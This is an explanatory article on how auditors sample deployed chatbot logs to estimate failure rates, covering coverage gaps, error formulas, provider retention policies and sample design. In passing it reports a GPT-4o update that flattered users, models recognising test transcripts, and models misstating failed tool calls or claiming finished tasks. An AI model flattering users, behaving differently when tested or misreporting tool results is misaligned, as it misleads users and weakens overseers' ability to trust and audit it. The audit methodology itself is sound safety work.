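# Sampling real AI conversations for safety audits when the logs are incomplete

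## What a sample of real conversations can show

A safety audit of a deployed AI system examines how the system behaves with its actual users. The auditor may work for the company that runs the system, a regulator or an outside research group. The question is usually how often the system does a particular unwanted thing, such as giving unsafe advice about self-harm or telling a user that it has finished a task when it has not. A popular assistant has far more conversations than anyone could read, so the auditor reads a sample and estimates the rate from it. Pollsters and census offices have long worked this way, and most of the theory an auditor needs comes from them.

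Companies do not store every conversation in a form that an auditor may read, and the gaps are systematic, with some users, countries and products missing altogether. An auditor can use a sample from an incomplete log to describe the conversations in that log, but needs a further argument to make a claim about the whole system.

NIST (2026), the US standards institute, says measurement after deployment is necessary to check that a system works as expected in real conditions and to track unforeseen outputs. It also says validated methods and common terminology for this work are at an early stage.

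### Prepared tests and real conversations

The tests companies run before release don't replace logs of real conversations, because the failure rates they produce depend on the prompts chosen. A prepared test is a set of prompts that somebody wrote or picked because they seemed likely to bring out a failure. If a model fails on 29% of them, it is capable of failing in that way, but a harder or easier set would have given a different figure.

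*Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (Williams, Sheahan and colleagues, 2026) compares test results with real rates for OpenAI's GPT-5 series. The test used real prompts on which models had misbehaved before. GPT-5.1 produced harassing content in 29.4% of the test responses and in about 70 of every 100,000 responses to real users, which is about 400 times lower. Dividing every test score by a constant would not give the real rates. GPT-5.4 failed on none of the test prompts about non-violent crime, but it failed about 11 times in 100,000 with real users. Between GPT-5 and GPT-5.1, failures involving violent crime went up in the test but fell by almost half in real use. The test got the direction of the change right in seven of the 13 cases in which the real rate changed by a factor of at least 1.5.

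Models can also recognise tests. Williams and colleagues asked GPT-5.2 whether a given transcript came from a test or from ordinary use. It labelled as tests at least 98.9% of the transcripts in every group of conventional tests, and 5.4% of the real conversations. Test transcripts therefore contain cues that a model can notice. The worry is that models behave better because of these cues, but this result does not show that the model did.

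Real conversations can also show failures that no test author thought of. In 2025 OpenAI released an update to its GPT-4o model that flattered users and agreed with them too readily, although, by OpenAI's own account, the prepared evaluations had generally looked good. In *Beyond Simulations*, Stamatis, Meyerhoff and colleagues (2026) ran four published tests on Ash, a chatbot built for mental-health support, and then examined 20,000 of its real conversations. On two of the tests, Ash and all the general-purpose models they tried scored close to 100%, so those tests could no longer distinguish one system from another. The real conversations included a case that a test author would probably not have invented. One user had worked out a private code of shapes and colours for self-harm and the strength of the urge, and when the user later wrote in the code alone, the product's safety classifier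 did not flag the messages.

Tests are still necessary. A failure that occurs once in ten million conversations will probably not turn up in a sample of one million, however serious it is. OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) puts the limit of the company's sampling method at about one case in 200,000 messages, and recommends deliberate attempts to provoke the model to find rare and severe dangers. Such tests show what can happen, while a sample of real use shows how often it does.

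Auditors can also use a rate to estimate a count, which is often what a regulator or a company's board wants to know. *Who's in Charge?* (2026), a study of conversations on Claude.ai, found that roughly 76 per 100,000 had a severe potential to distort the user's picture of reality. A chatbot with 100 million conversations a day would have about 76,000 such conversations daily if its users resembled those in the study.

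Developers are best placed to draw such samples, because outside evaluators generally have no access to private conversations, as Sheahan and Carroll (2026) point out in *Can public chat data predict real-world AI misalignments?*. As a substitute, they had current models write new replies to a public collection of older chats, and the resulting failure rates were on average within a factor of about three of the real ones. That is accurate enough to rank problems by size but too imprecise to state a rate.

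### What one record contains

The audit examines conversation records. One invented example comes from the phone app in Brazil at 21:14 on a Tuesday. The record opens with the system prompt, the standing instructions that the company or a business customer gives the model before the user types anything. The user first asks when a certain pharmacy in Recife closes. The model makes a tool call (a request to another program) to search the web, but the search returns an error. The model then answers that the pharmacy closes at ten. The user says thanks and leaves.

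The failure here is visible only in the tool call, so someone who saw only the user's and the model's words would find nothing wrong. An auditor can find only the failures that show up in the fields a log keeps. This limits the audit more when the system does more of its work through tools, and Williams and colleagues note that a typical session with a coding agent can involve hundreds of tool calls.

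Country, product and time let the auditor see who is in the sample and compare groups, though they are little help in judging whether a particular answer was a failure. Logs vary a good deal in what they include. *Priming, Path-dependence, and Plasticity* (2026), a study of how people phrase their requests to chatbots, describes two public collections of about a million conversations each. WildChat has full transcripts along with geographical information, technical details of each request and a scrambled form of the user's network address. LMSYS-Chat-1M has less of this additional information.

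### The running example and its vocabulary

A hypothetical assistant has 100 million conversations a week. This figure and all later ones for the assistant are invented. Its traffic falls into four parts.

| Part | Conversations a week | Contents |
|---|---|---|
| A | 50 million | Consumer conversations that the auditor can read |
| B | 20 million | Conversations of consumers who opted out, used temporary chats or deleted them |
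| C | 20 million | Business traffic through the company's own API, the interface by which a customer's software sends requests to the model |
| D | 10 million | Traffic through other companies' cloud platforms |

The *target population* is all the conversations the audit is meant to describe. Here that is all 100 million, because the auditor wants a figure for the assistant as a whole. The *sampling frame* is the list or log from which the auditor draws the sample, which here is the log of part A. *Coverage* is the share of the target population that is in the frame, which is 50 million out of 100 million, or 50%. *TED-On* (2019), which adapts survey researchers' catalogue of errors to data from online platforms, repeats a point from survey textbooks that coverage error exists before anyone draws a sample, so drawing the sample more carefully cannot remove it.

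A frame can also contain too many entries. The University of Michigan's glossary entry *Coverage error* counts any departure from a one-to-one match between frame and population as coverage error. Examples would be tests by the company's own staff in the log of part A, or a conversation that the system had stored twice.

Part B is *nonresponse*, meaning conversations that belong to the population but that the auditor cannot read because the user opted out, deleted them or declined to share them. Survey researchers usually distinguish a household that refuses the interview from one that was never on the list. The distinction is less clear for chat logs, since a company may know how many conversations its opted-out users had while an auditor may read none of them. Parts C and D are missing because they come through other *logging channels*, the routes by which conversations are recorded, such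 as a consumer app or an API. The auditor in the example has only the consumer app's logs. Real audits have gaps of both kinds. Williams and colleagues left out temporary chats and API traffic, among much else, and say that their rates best describe the conversations that remained.

### From 40 failures to a rate

The auditor now draws 200,000 conversations at random from part A, about as many as Williams and colleagues analysed for each of three of their four models. Random means that every conversation in the log has the same known chance of selection, here 1 in 250. Groves and Couper, in *Designing Surveys Acknowledging Nonresponse*, define the *weight* of a sampled case as the reciprocal of that chance. Each sampled conversation therefore has a weight of 250, which means it represents itself and 249 others that nobody will read.

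A *grader*, which is a language model or a person, decides whether each conversation contains a failure. Suppose it finds 40 failures in 200,000 conversations. The *failure rate*, the share of conversations in which the system does the unwanted thing, is then 20 per 100,000. Multiplying the 40 failures by the weight gives an estimate of 10,000 failures a week in part A.

Another random sample might have produced 35 or 46 failures instead of 40. For rare events, the typical scatter in a count is about its square root, which for 40 is a little over 6. Subtracting and adding twice that amount gives a range of roughly 27 to 53 failures, or about 14 to 26 per 100,000. An exact calculation, which allows for small counts scattering further upwards than downwards, raises the upper end to 27, so the 95% interval for part A is about 14 to 27 per 100,000. This means that if the auditor repeated the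 whole exercise many times, about 95% of the resulting intervals would contain the true rate for part A.

The interval depends on the grader's verdicts being correct, which is a large assumption when failures are rare. In a random sample of 600 conversations, the model that Stamatis and colleagues used as a grader flagged 11 as involving self-harm or suicide risk, and clinicians confirmed six. They had deliberately set it to be over-cautious, and five false alarms in nearly 600 conversations is not bad. At the same rate, though, 200,000 conversations would yield about 1,700 false alarms, among which 40 real failures would be hard to find. The 40 failures in the example are therefore ones that a person has confirmed, on the further assumption that the grader missed none.

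Heavy users also affect how uncertain the estimate is. *RAW* (2026), a paper on measuring refusals from the logs of deployed models, warns that such logs usually contain repeated users and advises computing the uncertainty by user. If the auditor samples individual conversations at random and wants only this week's rate, the simple interval holds even when a few people cause most of the failures. It does not hold if the auditor samples users and reads everything they wrote. If the 40 failures came from eight users with five each, the data would contain only eight independent events, and the interval would widen to roughly 6 to 34 per 100,000. The simple interval is also unreliable for estimating next month's rate, since those eight people may have left by then.

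### The error from leaving conversations out

The interval of 14 to 27 concerns part A. Suppose that the auditor nevertheless reports 20 per 100,000 as the rate for the whole assistant. The size of the mistake follows from a short piece of algebra. Write *m* for the missing share of the population, *r* for the failure rate among the included conversations and *q* for the rate among the missing ones. The true overall rate is (1 − *m*)*r* + *mq*. Subtract this from *r*, the rate that the auditor reports, and what remains is

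error = *m* × (*r* − *q*),

or in words, the missing share times the difference between the failure rates of included and missing conversations. Groves and Couper derive this for people who do not answer surveys, and *Weighting a Census as a Non-Probability Sample* (2026) applies the same expression to people whom Uruguay's 2023 census failed to count. The reason for the absence makes no difference to the arithmetic, so the formula holds for parts B, C and D alike.

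In the example, half of the conversations are missing, so *m* is 0.5. If the missing conversations fail at 60 per 100,000, the true rate is 40 and the auditor has reported 20, an error of 0.5 × (20 − 60), or −20. If they fail at 5 per 100,000, the true rate is 12.5 and the reported rate is 7.5 too high. If they fail at 20 per 100,000, the same rate as the logged conversations, there is no error.

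Because the two factors multiply, neither alone gives the size of the error. Groves and Couper illustrate this with a made-up survey of spending on clothes in which those who answer spend an average of $201. If 40% of people don't answer and they spend an average of $228, the estimate is $10.80 too low. If only 5% don't answer but they spend an average of $501, it is $15 too low, so the survey with the far higher response rate has the larger error. Real surveys roughly follow this pattern. The National Research Council's *Nonresponse Bias* (2013) cites a compilation of 59 studies that found very little correlation between the share of people missing and the measured bias. An auditor who reports 50% coverage has shown how much room there is for error, but not how large the error is.

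Collecting a bigger sample doesn't correct for the missing logs, because the formula has no term for sample size. Suppose the true rate is 20 per 100,000 in part A and 60 per 100,000 in the missing half, so that the rate for the whole assistant is 40 per 100,000.

| Conversations read from part A | Failures expected | 95% interval, per 100,000 | Error from the missing half, per 100,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
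| 20,000 | 4 | 5 to 51 | −20 |
| 200,000 | 40 | 14 to 27 | −20 |
| 2,000,000 | 400 | 18 to 22 | −20 |
| All 50 million | 10,000 | exactly 20 | −20 |

Only the smallest sample has an interval that contains the true figure of 40, and only because that interval is so wide. Larger samples make the auditor more confident in a number that is wrong by half. Reading all of part A removes the remaining sampling error but doesn't reduce the error from leaving out everything outside part A.

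A large survey can be less accurate than a much smaller one. *Unrepresentative Big Surveys Significantly Overestimate US Vaccine Uptake* (Bradley, Kuriwaki and colleagues, 2021) compared surveys that asked American adults whether they had received a first dose of a COVID-19 vaccine. One recruited active Facebook users and collected about 250,000 responses a week. By May 2021 its estimate was 17 percentage points too high, with a margin of error too small to see on a chart. Another used a panel of about 1,000 people, recruited by post from a list of addresses and given tablets if they had no internet at home. Its estimate was about 4 points off at the same date, and its intervals contained the official figure in 10 of 11 rounds. The gap term in the formula explains part of the Facebook survey's error. People without a college degree were less likely to be vaccinated, and the survey had far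 too few of them and did not weight its responses to correct for education.

Bradley and colleagues could measure the 17 points because the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention published a count of the doses given. The auditor of the invented assistant has no such count for parts B, C and D, so the auditor knows *m* and *r* but has to find evidence about *q*.

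## Listing what the logs leave out

To look for evidence about *q*, the auditor first has to know which conversations are missing and why. In the invented assistant, the missing half includes a chat that a teenager deleted and requests from a bank whose software sends thousands an hour. There is no reason to expect the same failures in both, so the auditor writes an inventory that separates them by cause. It starts from all use of the model and records each filter between that use and the readable log. A filter is anything that removes conversations, such as a user's privacy setting, a contract, a deletion rule or a decision by the auditor.

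For each filter, the inventory records how much the filter removes, why, and whether the missing conversations probably fail more or less often than the logged ones. The amount removed gives *m* in the error formula, and the reason shows whether anyone could still obtain the conversations. The comparison of failure rates is the auditor's guess. Auditors should write it down before any results come in, because afterwards it is tempting to pick whichever guess makes the final figure look right.

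A company can count conversations that it is not allowed to read, which makes the sizes of the missing groups easier to find. *How People Use ChatGPT* (Chatterji, Cunningham and colleagues, 2025) reports that ChatGPT's consumer plans carried 2,627 million messages a day in June 2025. This is an exact count of all messages on those plans, and the authors could break it down by country, subscription and age band, although they classified the text of a far narrower sample. Billing records can provide the sizes for business customers, because OpenAI treats usage statistics and billing information as system data, separate from what customers write.

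Filters overlap, so adding up the number of conversations each one removes can count some conversations twice. In the invented assistant, the week included 12 million conversations from opted-out users, 6 million temporary chats and 4 million deleted conversations. These add up to 22 million, but 1 million of the temporary chats and 1 million of the deleted conversations came from opted-out users, so part B holds only 20 million. The auditor can avoid double counting by putting the filters in a fixed order and assigning each conversation to the first one that removes it.

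### Two published exclusion lists

Williams and colleagues measured real failure rates on ChatGPT conversations from users who let OpenAI use their data to improve its models. They excluded Temporary Chats (which don't appear in a user's history), ChatGPT Enterprise, the API, Codex (OpenAI's coding agent) and traffic from OpenAI employees. They also excluded conversations with file attachments, which their software could not process. Because of these gaps, they caution that the rates best describe the conversations that remained.

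The remedy for each exclusion depends on its cause. Better software would recover the attachments, but not the conversations of users who opted out. Employee traffic may not belong in the target population at all if the audit is about the public.

The exclusions also probably leave out different kinds of failure. A log without attachments contains hardly any cases of a model misreporting an uploaded document, such as a contract. Codex sessions involve many tool calls, which give the model more chances to misstate what a tool did. Deceiving users about tool use is one of the behaviours that Williams and colleagues track.

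Some filters are easy to overlook because they come from the study's method. Williams and colleagues studied only the "Thinking" versions of the GPT-5 models, so conversations with other versions are missing too. Their graders judged only the last reply in each transcript, so failures in earlier replies did not count. Both filters belong in an inventory, even though the second removes parts of conversations instead of whole ones.

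Chatterji and colleagues studied what people use ChatGPT for by sampling about 1.1 million conversations from the consumer plans and classifying one message from each. They excluded users who had opted out of training, users who gave their age as under 18, deleted conversations, and accounts that were no longer active or that OpenAI had banned. The study also left out Business, Enterprise and Education plans.

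They also excluded people who used ChatGPT without logging in, whom they describe as a minority of users. Logged-out use began in April 2024, but the dataset contained such messages only from March 2025, so they dropped these messages throughout for consistency. The table they sampled from was itself a random sample, taken at a rate that had changed over time, so they adjusted their weights to account for it. Random sampling of this kind does no harm if the auditor knows the rate, but if nobody mentions it, the auditor's weights will be wrong.

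Of the two lists, the one in Williams and colleagues has no entry for minors, banned accounts or deleted chats, so readers can't tell from the list alone whether those conversations were in the sample. An inventory should therefore have a line for each group that an outsider might expect to be missing, with a zero in the size column for any group that the auditor kept.

### Why small exclusions matter more for safety

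Leaving out banned accounts makes little difference to a study of usage. Suppose that 250,000 of the 50 million conversations in part A, or half a percent, come from accounts that the company later banned. Removing them can change the share of conversations about any topic, such as writing, by at most half a percentage point.

A rare failure can be concentrated in that half percent. If 2% of the banned accounts' conversations contain the failure, those accounts produce 5,000 failures, half of the 10,000 in part A. Removing them would leave 5,000 failures among 49.75 million conversations and lower the measured rate from 20 to about 10 per 100,000.

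The 2% is invented, and the real figure could be much lower. A company may ban someone for repeatedly asking for help with a crime even if the model refused every time, in which case those conversations contain no failures. But people who get banned have often tried hard to make the model misbehave, so an auditor needs a good reason to leave out their conversations.

Excluding minors from the logs can remove the failure an audit is meant to measure. If the audit asks how often the assistant gives children extreme diet plans, the only cases left in the logs will involve children who gave a false age. The excluded group may also be large. Chatterji and colleagues found that users aged 18 to 25 sent nearly half of all messages from adults, and use probably doesn't drop sharply just below 18.

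Deleted chats raise a different worry, because users may have deleted them for what they contained. In a copyright case that news publishers brought against OpenAI, the company argued that the deleted conversations would add nothing useful to the tens of billions it had kept. The magistrate judge, Wang (2025), replied in *In re OpenAI, Inc., Copyright Infringement Litigation* that this assumes the deleted and retained conversations do not materially differ. Wang gave the hypothetical example of someone who uses ChatGPT to get around a newspaper's paywall, hears about the lawsuit and asks OpenAI to delete everything. Wang encouraged the parties to propose a way to find out whether the two sets of conversations differ.

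A month later the district judge, Sidney Stein, called it a "permissible inference" that some users would want to delete chats because they were infringing copyright, according to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Fails To Pare Back Order To Preserve User Data* (2025). Neither judge had data on how the pools differed, so the inference is weaker than a measurement, but the same reasoning applies to safety. Someone who has talked to a chatbot about suicide may delete the chat so that their family won't find it. Other people delete chats to keep their list tidy, and auditors can't tell from the size of the gap which motive is more common.

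From May 2025, Wang's order made OpenAI keep conversations that it would otherwise have erased, but it could not restore those already erased. Wang later ordered the company to hand over 20 million anonymised logs from December 2022 to November 2024. The law firm Anderson Kill notes that even this court-ordered sample has the usual gaps, since it leaves out temporary chats, deleted chats and Enterprise logs.

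Usage studies have the opposite weakness. Leaving out a large block of ordinary users seriously distorts their results, while leaving out half a percent of unusual users makes little difference. Chatterji and colleagues found that 73% of messages in June 2025 were unrelated to work, a figure that would presumably be lower if the study had included business plans. An auditor who borrows a published exclusion list should therefore check what the original study was meant to measure.

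### Permission to train, permission to review, and retention

Opting out normally stops a company from training on a user's conversations, but the company may still store them and its staff may still read them for other purposes. OpenAI's policy for consumer services allows authorised staff and contractors to view content to investigate abuse or a security incident, to provide support, to handle legal matters and, unless the user has opted out, to improve model performance.

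An audit by random sample does not fit easily into that list. Abuse investigators start from a suspicion, whereas an auditor needs mostly unsuspicious conversations. Measuring a failure rate also closely resembles improving the model, which is the purpose the user refused. The inventory should therefore list these chats as "stored, but closed to this audit" rather than "does not exist", because a regulator or a change in the terms could still make them available.

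The main providers' rules for consumers differ in the details. The comparison below draws on OpenAI's policy, Anthropic's *How long do you store my data?* and Google's *Gemini Apps Privacy Notice*.

| Provider | Temporary or incognito chats | Chats that the user deletes | What safety work can still use |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI (ChatGPT) | No training; a copy may stay for up to 30 days | Gone within 30 days, except copies already stripped of identity or needed for security or legal reasons | Staff may read chats to investigate abuse, whatever the training setting |
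| Anthropic (Claude) | No training | Gone from back-end storage within 30 days, with exceptions for law and policy enforcement | Chats that automated systems flag may stay for up to 2 years, and their safety scores for up to 7 |
| Google (Gemini) | No training; kept for 72 hours | Chats that human reviewers have seen stay for up to 3 years | Human reviewers may help protect users even when the user has turned activity storage off |

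The retention periods determine how soon the auditor must draw the sample. Google's period for temporary chats is 72 hours, so an auditor with permission to read them would need to select them within that time and could not go back for more later if the first results looked odd.

Old logs can also be misleading because companies keep conversations longer when something seemed wrong with them. According to Anthropic's *How long do you store my organization's data?*, the company normally deletes API inputs and outputs within 30 days but keeps them longer if it needs them to enforce its usage policy. An auditor looking for last spring's API traffic will find little except what Anthropic kept for enforcement or legal reasons and what customers arranged to store. A failure rate computed from these conversations would probably be far too high.

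Feedback has a similar effect on a smaller scale. According to OpenAI's *How your data is used to improve model performance*, if a user who has opted out presses thumbs up or thumbs down, OpenAI may use the entire conversation for training. The training log therefore includes some opted-out users, but only the conversations they liked or disliked enough to rate. The auditor should label these conversations, keep them separate from the random sample, and not treat them as typical of people who opt out.

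An opt-out at OpenAI applies to new conversations, while Anthropic also stops using a person's earlier chats for future training. Someone who opts out at both companies could therefore still have chats from before the opt-out in OpenAI's log but none in Anthropic's.

### Business customers and zero data retention

By default, OpenAI does not train on what business customers send through its API, but it keeps abuse-monitoring logs, which may contain prompts and responses, for up to 30 days. Approved customers can have their content left out of these logs. The strictest arrangement, available only to businesses, is *zero data retention*, a contract under which the provider does not keep a customer's conversations. Axios' *OpenAI previews zero-retention safety system as Anthropic requires data logs* (2026) reports that OpenAI's zero-retention controls do not apply to its consumer plans, free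 or paid.

These contracts can remove whole countries' business traffic from the logs. A company that wants OpenAI to store its data in Japan, India, Canada or several other regions must first accept either zero data retention or a related control that also keeps its content out of the abuse logs. OpenAI does not require this for storage in the United States. An auditor with access to the API logs would therefore see too little traffic from customers who care where their data is stored, most of whom are probably outside the United States. The inventory should break down this exclusion by country if the company can supply the counts.

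Under zero data retention, OpenAI still uses software to check each request as it arrives. In August 2026 it also previewed Private Safety Processing, a system that looks for patterns across related requests. OpenAI's *Offering Zero Data Retention for frontier models* (2026) explains that the customer's text stays on the customer's own systems or under encryption keys that the customer controls. OpenAI receives only the category and severity of an alert, except that it keeps suspected images of child sexual abuse for review.

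An auditor without a sample can still get some information from the alerts, which show that something happened and roughly how often. But the auditor cannot read the text behind an alert to check whether it was false, or read the conversations that raised no alert to see what the software missed. The software also looks mainly for misuse by customers, so it may never flag a model that confidently gives a customer the wrong drug dose.

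Anthropic, by contrast, has since June 2026 kept prompts and outputs by default for at least 30 days for its most capable models, on every platform that offers them. It calls these covered models, and they currently comprise the Fable and Mythos series. Anthropic's *Data retention practices for Covered Models* explains that some attacks become visible only across many requests, such as sending hundreds of slight variations of a forbidden prompt in the hope that one will work.

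The retained conversations are of limited help to an auditor because no Anthropic employee can read them by default. People get access only through a controlled route, for instance after an automated system has flagged something. An auditor would need new permission to draw a random sample.

The rule also makes coverage depend on the model. Anthropic's *Covered Models* says that customers with zero-retention contracts can keep using other Claude models under their existing terms. A hospital with such a contract could therefore appear in the logs only when it uses Fable. If failure rates differ between the two models' logs, the cause may be the customers rather than the models. Anthropic is also temporarily letting eligible customers use the Fable models with zero retention, which further complicates the comparison.

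Those customers are waiting for a system that keeps a log but stores it elsewhere. Anthropic's *Developing Enterprise Frontier Safeguards with our customers* describes safeguards that let a customer store the monitoring data in its own cloud account and that send automated alerts to the customer's staff. The developer's auditor would have to ask each customer for access, and those that agree may not be typical.

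### Other companies' clouds and users' own machines

Real developers also sell access through other companies' clouds, as in part D of the example. When a customer uses a covered Claude model through Amazon Bedrock or Google's platform, the retained data stays with Amazon or Google, and the model's developer has no log.

Published research tends to have the same limit. A 2026 report in Anthropic's Economic Index, a series on how people use Claude, covers the company's chat, office and coding products and the "1P API", meaning API traffic that comes directly through Anthropic. A reader who misses the "1P" and takes "API" to mean all business use will overestimate the coverage.

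Some products built on another company's model keep even fewer records. Microsoft opted its 365 Copilot services out of the abuse moderation, including human review, that it offers with OpenAI's models on Azure, its cloud platform. Monitoring of the Copilot services happens in real time, and Microsoft has no standing access to customers' data. For an entry like this, the auditor may be able to learn little more than the number of requests.

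Open-weight models are the hardest case. Their developers publish the model's weights, the numbers that determine how it responds, so that anyone can download and run it. Conversations on a user's own computer never reach the developer. The number of missing conversations is also unknown, because download counts are almost useless for estimating use. One copy may go unused while another serves a product with a million users. People can also retrain their copies or strip out the safety training, until it is doubtful whether the audit still describes the same system. It is sensible to write "unknown" in the size column and limit the audit's claim to use that passes through servers whose operators can count it.

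### The finished inventory

The table below is the inventory for the invented assistant, for an audit of unsafe advice about self-harm. All the figures are invented, including the split of part C into customers with and without zero retention. The last column contains guesses, and evidence about users who opt out or delete may overturn some of them. For a different failure, only the guesses would change, not the sizes. In an audit of false reports that a task is finished, for example, the business rows would be the most worrying, because software agents do much of their work there.

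An auditor who copies the table should add the source of each count and the date each rule applied. Retention rules change, as they did for OpenAI in May 2025 and for Anthropic in June 2026, and an inventory made before a change doesn't describe the logs kept after it. The counts usually come from the company, so someone still has to check them.

| Filter, in order | Removed, millions a week | Left, millions a week | Reason | What still exists | Likely link to the failure |
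|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Copies on users' own machines | 0 | 100 | The company has not published the weights | Nothing to find | None here; for an open-weight model, write "unknown" |
| Other companies' clouds (part D) | 10 | 90 | The traffic runs on another company's systems | Counts; some logs at the cloud company or the customer | Unknown; depends on whether customers run health or companion apps |
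| Own API, zero data retention (part C) | 6 | 84 | Contract | Counts and safety alerts, no text | Probably lower if most of it is office work; hospitals could reverse this |
| Own API, ordinary contracts (part C) | 14 | 70 | Contract allows abuse monitoring but not this audit | Text for 30 days | Unknown; a few companion apps could dominate |
| Users who opted out of training (part B) | 12 | 58 | User's setting | Text, closed to this audit | Unknown; private people may discuss more sensitive things |
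| Temporary chats (part B) | 5 | 53 | User's choice for one chat | Text for up to 30 days, closed to this audit | Probably higher; people may choose this mode for sensitive subjects |
| Deleted chats (part B) | 3 | 50 | User's choice afterwards | Counts; text for up to 30 days | Probably higher; the content may be the reason for deleting |
| Banned accounts | 0 | 50 | Auditor keeps them in | Full text | Dropping them could lower the measured rate |
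| Users who give their age as under 18 | 0 | 50 | Auditor keeps them in | Full text | Dropping them would hide failures involving children |
| Chats with attachments | 0 | 50 | Auditor keeps them in | Full text and files | Probably weak for this failure |

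## Drawing the sample: unit, period, groups and weights

The inventory leaves 50 million readable conversations in part A, and the auditor plans to read 200,000 of them. The auditor first has to decide what to count, which days to cover and whether to give some kinds of conversation a higher chance of selection. Each of these decisions can change the reported rate even if the assistant's behavior stays the same.

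### What to count

An auditor can count messages, conversations, sessions or users. A session is a stretch of use without a long break or, for a coding agent, all the work on one task. The table gives invented figures for one week of part A.

| Unit | Number in the week | Number with a failure | Rate per 100,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Message (the assistant's replies only) | 400 million | 20,000 | 5 |
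| Conversation | 50 million | 10,000 | 20 |
| Session | 25 million | 8,000 | 32 |
| User | 10 million | 4,000 | 40 |

All four rates describe the same failures. The rate per reply is the lowest because most replies in a failed conversation are harmless. The rate per user is the highest because each user had several conversations in which something could go wrong. The rate per user also rises with the length of the period, since more users will meet at least one failure over a month even if the rate per reply stays at 5. A rate per user therefore means little unless the auditor states the period.

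Published figures differ by unit in the same way. OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) estimates that 0.07% of users active in a given week and 0.01% of messages showed possible signs of psychosis or mania. For heightened emotional attachment to ChatGPT, the figures were 0.15% and 0.03%. The figures for suicide, 0.15% of users and 0.05% of messages, are harder to compare because the first covers explicit signs of planning or intent, while the second also covers implicit signs and suicidal thoughts.

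The unit also determines how much influence heavy users have. In a random sample of conversations, someone who had 200 conversations counts 200 times as much as someone who had one. Chatterji and colleagues drew two samples from the same group of about 130,000 ChatGPT users. One had 1.58 million messages and represented each user in proportion to how much they wrote, so it describes overall message traffic. The other had at most six messages per user, which limited the influence of heavy users and so comes closer to describing the people.

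Chatterji and colleagues drew one message per conversation for their main sample, so long and short conversations count equally. A message in a 40-message conversation was one fortieth as likely to be picked as a message that stood alone. If a model tends to fail late in long conversations, a sample like this will contain few of those failures unless the auditor weights for length.

Heavy users matter because they behave differently from light users. In *Adopt ≠ Adapt*, Hicke and Tomlinson (2026) studied six months of conversations with Microsoft's Bing Copilot. People who used it on more days gave it more complex and more professional tasks, and the differences between light and heavy users were about ten times as large as the changes in individual users over time. To compare these groups, Hicke and Tomlinson averaged within each day, then over each user's days, then over users, so a day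 with 30 conversations counted no more than a day with one.

*Depression Symptoms and Relational Patterns in 187k ChatGPT Histories* (2026) likewise uses one value per participant, so that a few people with many conversations do not dominate the results, and repeats the analysis by conversation as a check. Auditors can do the same with little extra work. A large gap between the two results means that heavy users encounter the failure at a different rate from other people.

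Counting users requires a reliable way to recognise them. For the public WildChat collection, Hicke and Tomlinson had only scrambled network addresses, which people at an office or university may share. They dropped 3,099 addresses that looked shared or unusually busy, which removed 677,000 conversations.

The audit of part A will count conversations, because whether a reply about self-harm is unsafe often depends on what the user said earlier. For coding agents, a session is usually the better unit. Anthropic found that when people wrote a blog post or article with Claude, the median conversation in its chat and office products took 13 rounds, while the median session in its coding product had one human prompt. If an audit counted users' messages, a typical article written in the chat and office products would count about 13 times as much as one written in the coding product.

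### Which days to cover

In June 2026 Anthropic reported that personal matters made up about 35% of conversations in its chat and office products on weekdays and just under 50% at weekends. Emotional support and medical questions were among the subjects that grew at weekends, so an auditor who samples Tuesday's conversations will probably find less unsafe advice about self-harm than one who samples Sunday's.

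The day of the week can have a modest effect on the failure rate. Suppose that personal conversations in part A fail 45 times in 100,000 and all others 5 times, and that a weekend day has half the traffic of a weekday. If personal conversations make up 35% of traffic on weekdays and 50% at weekends, the failure rate per 100,000 is 19 on weekdays, 25 at weekends and 20 for the whole week. A sample from Sunday alone would therefore overstate the weekly rate by a quarter.

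Covering whole weeks avoids most of this problem. A ten-day window that starts on a Friday contains four weekend days, which is 40% of the window, compared with 29% of a normal week. The auditor also needs a rule for conversations that cross the start or end of the window. Williams and colleagues used the date of the user's last message.

A whole week can still be unusual. The rates in *Who's in Charge?* cover 12 to 19 December 2025, just before Christmas. Anthropic's *Economic Index March 2026 report* (2026) found that coursework fell from 19% to 12% of conversations between its November and February samples, partly because students in some countries were on winter break. On 14 April 2026, the day before the US filing deadline, tax questions were eight times as common as on an average day in May.

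Anthropic's earlier Economic Index reports each used a seven-day sample. For the June report, the company instead sampled some conversations every day, which also shows patterns within the day, such as requests for sleep advice peaking around 5 a.m. A safety audit would benefit from the same change. Spreading 200,000 conversations over a year takes no more reading than drawing them from one week, and no single holiday or news story can dominate the result. But the auditor learns less about any particular week, which is a problem if the company has just released a new model.

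Comparing models requires more than a week of conversations from each. Williams and colleagues found that, for the median type of failure, rates varied more within one GPT-5-series model's deployment than from one model to the next. For the types that varied most, the changes between models were larger. OpenAI also updated the system prompt during deployments, so some of the variation within a deployment may come from new instructions rather than different users. Even so, an auditor who compares one week of an old model with one week of its successor could easily mistake ordinary variation for an effect of the new model.

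*RAW* reports that, in a set of riskier WildChat conversations, one fixed version of GPT-4-Turbo refused 8.4% of requests in November 2023 and 25.4% in March 2024. The model had not changed, so people had probably begun to ask it for different things.

For GPT-5.4, Williams and colleagues decided in advance to sample from 7 to 21 days after release. Two full weeks balance weekdays and weekends, and skipping the first week leaves out some people who are only trying out a new model.

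### Dividing the log into groups

If the sample is random, reviewers will mostly read the most common kinds of conversation, which may be the safest. In *Who's in Charge?*, about 8% of conversations on relationships and lifestyle had a moderate or severe potential to distort the user's beliefs, values or actions. The figure was below 1% for software development, which made up about 40% of use.

The auditor can divide the log into *strata*, groups of conversations to sample separately. Suppose 5 million conversations in part A concern health or relationships and fail at a rate of 110 per 100,000, while the other 45 million fail at a rate of 10 per 100,000. Under proportional allocation, each stratum's share of the sample matches its share of the log. Under equal allocation, the auditor reads 100,000 conversations from each stratum.

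| Allocation | Stratum | Conversations read | Failures expected | Weight | Failures × weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Proportional | Health and relationships | 20,000 | 22 | 250 | 5,500 |
| Proportional | Everything else | 180,000 | 18 | 250 | 4,500 |
| Equal | Health and relationships | 100,000 | 110 | 50 | 5,500 |
| Equal | Everything else | 100,000 | 10 | 450 | 4,500 |

Both designs give an estimate of 10,000 failures a week once the auditor applies the weights. Without the weights, the equal design's 120 failures in 200,000 conversations give a rate of 60 per 100,000, three times the true rate.

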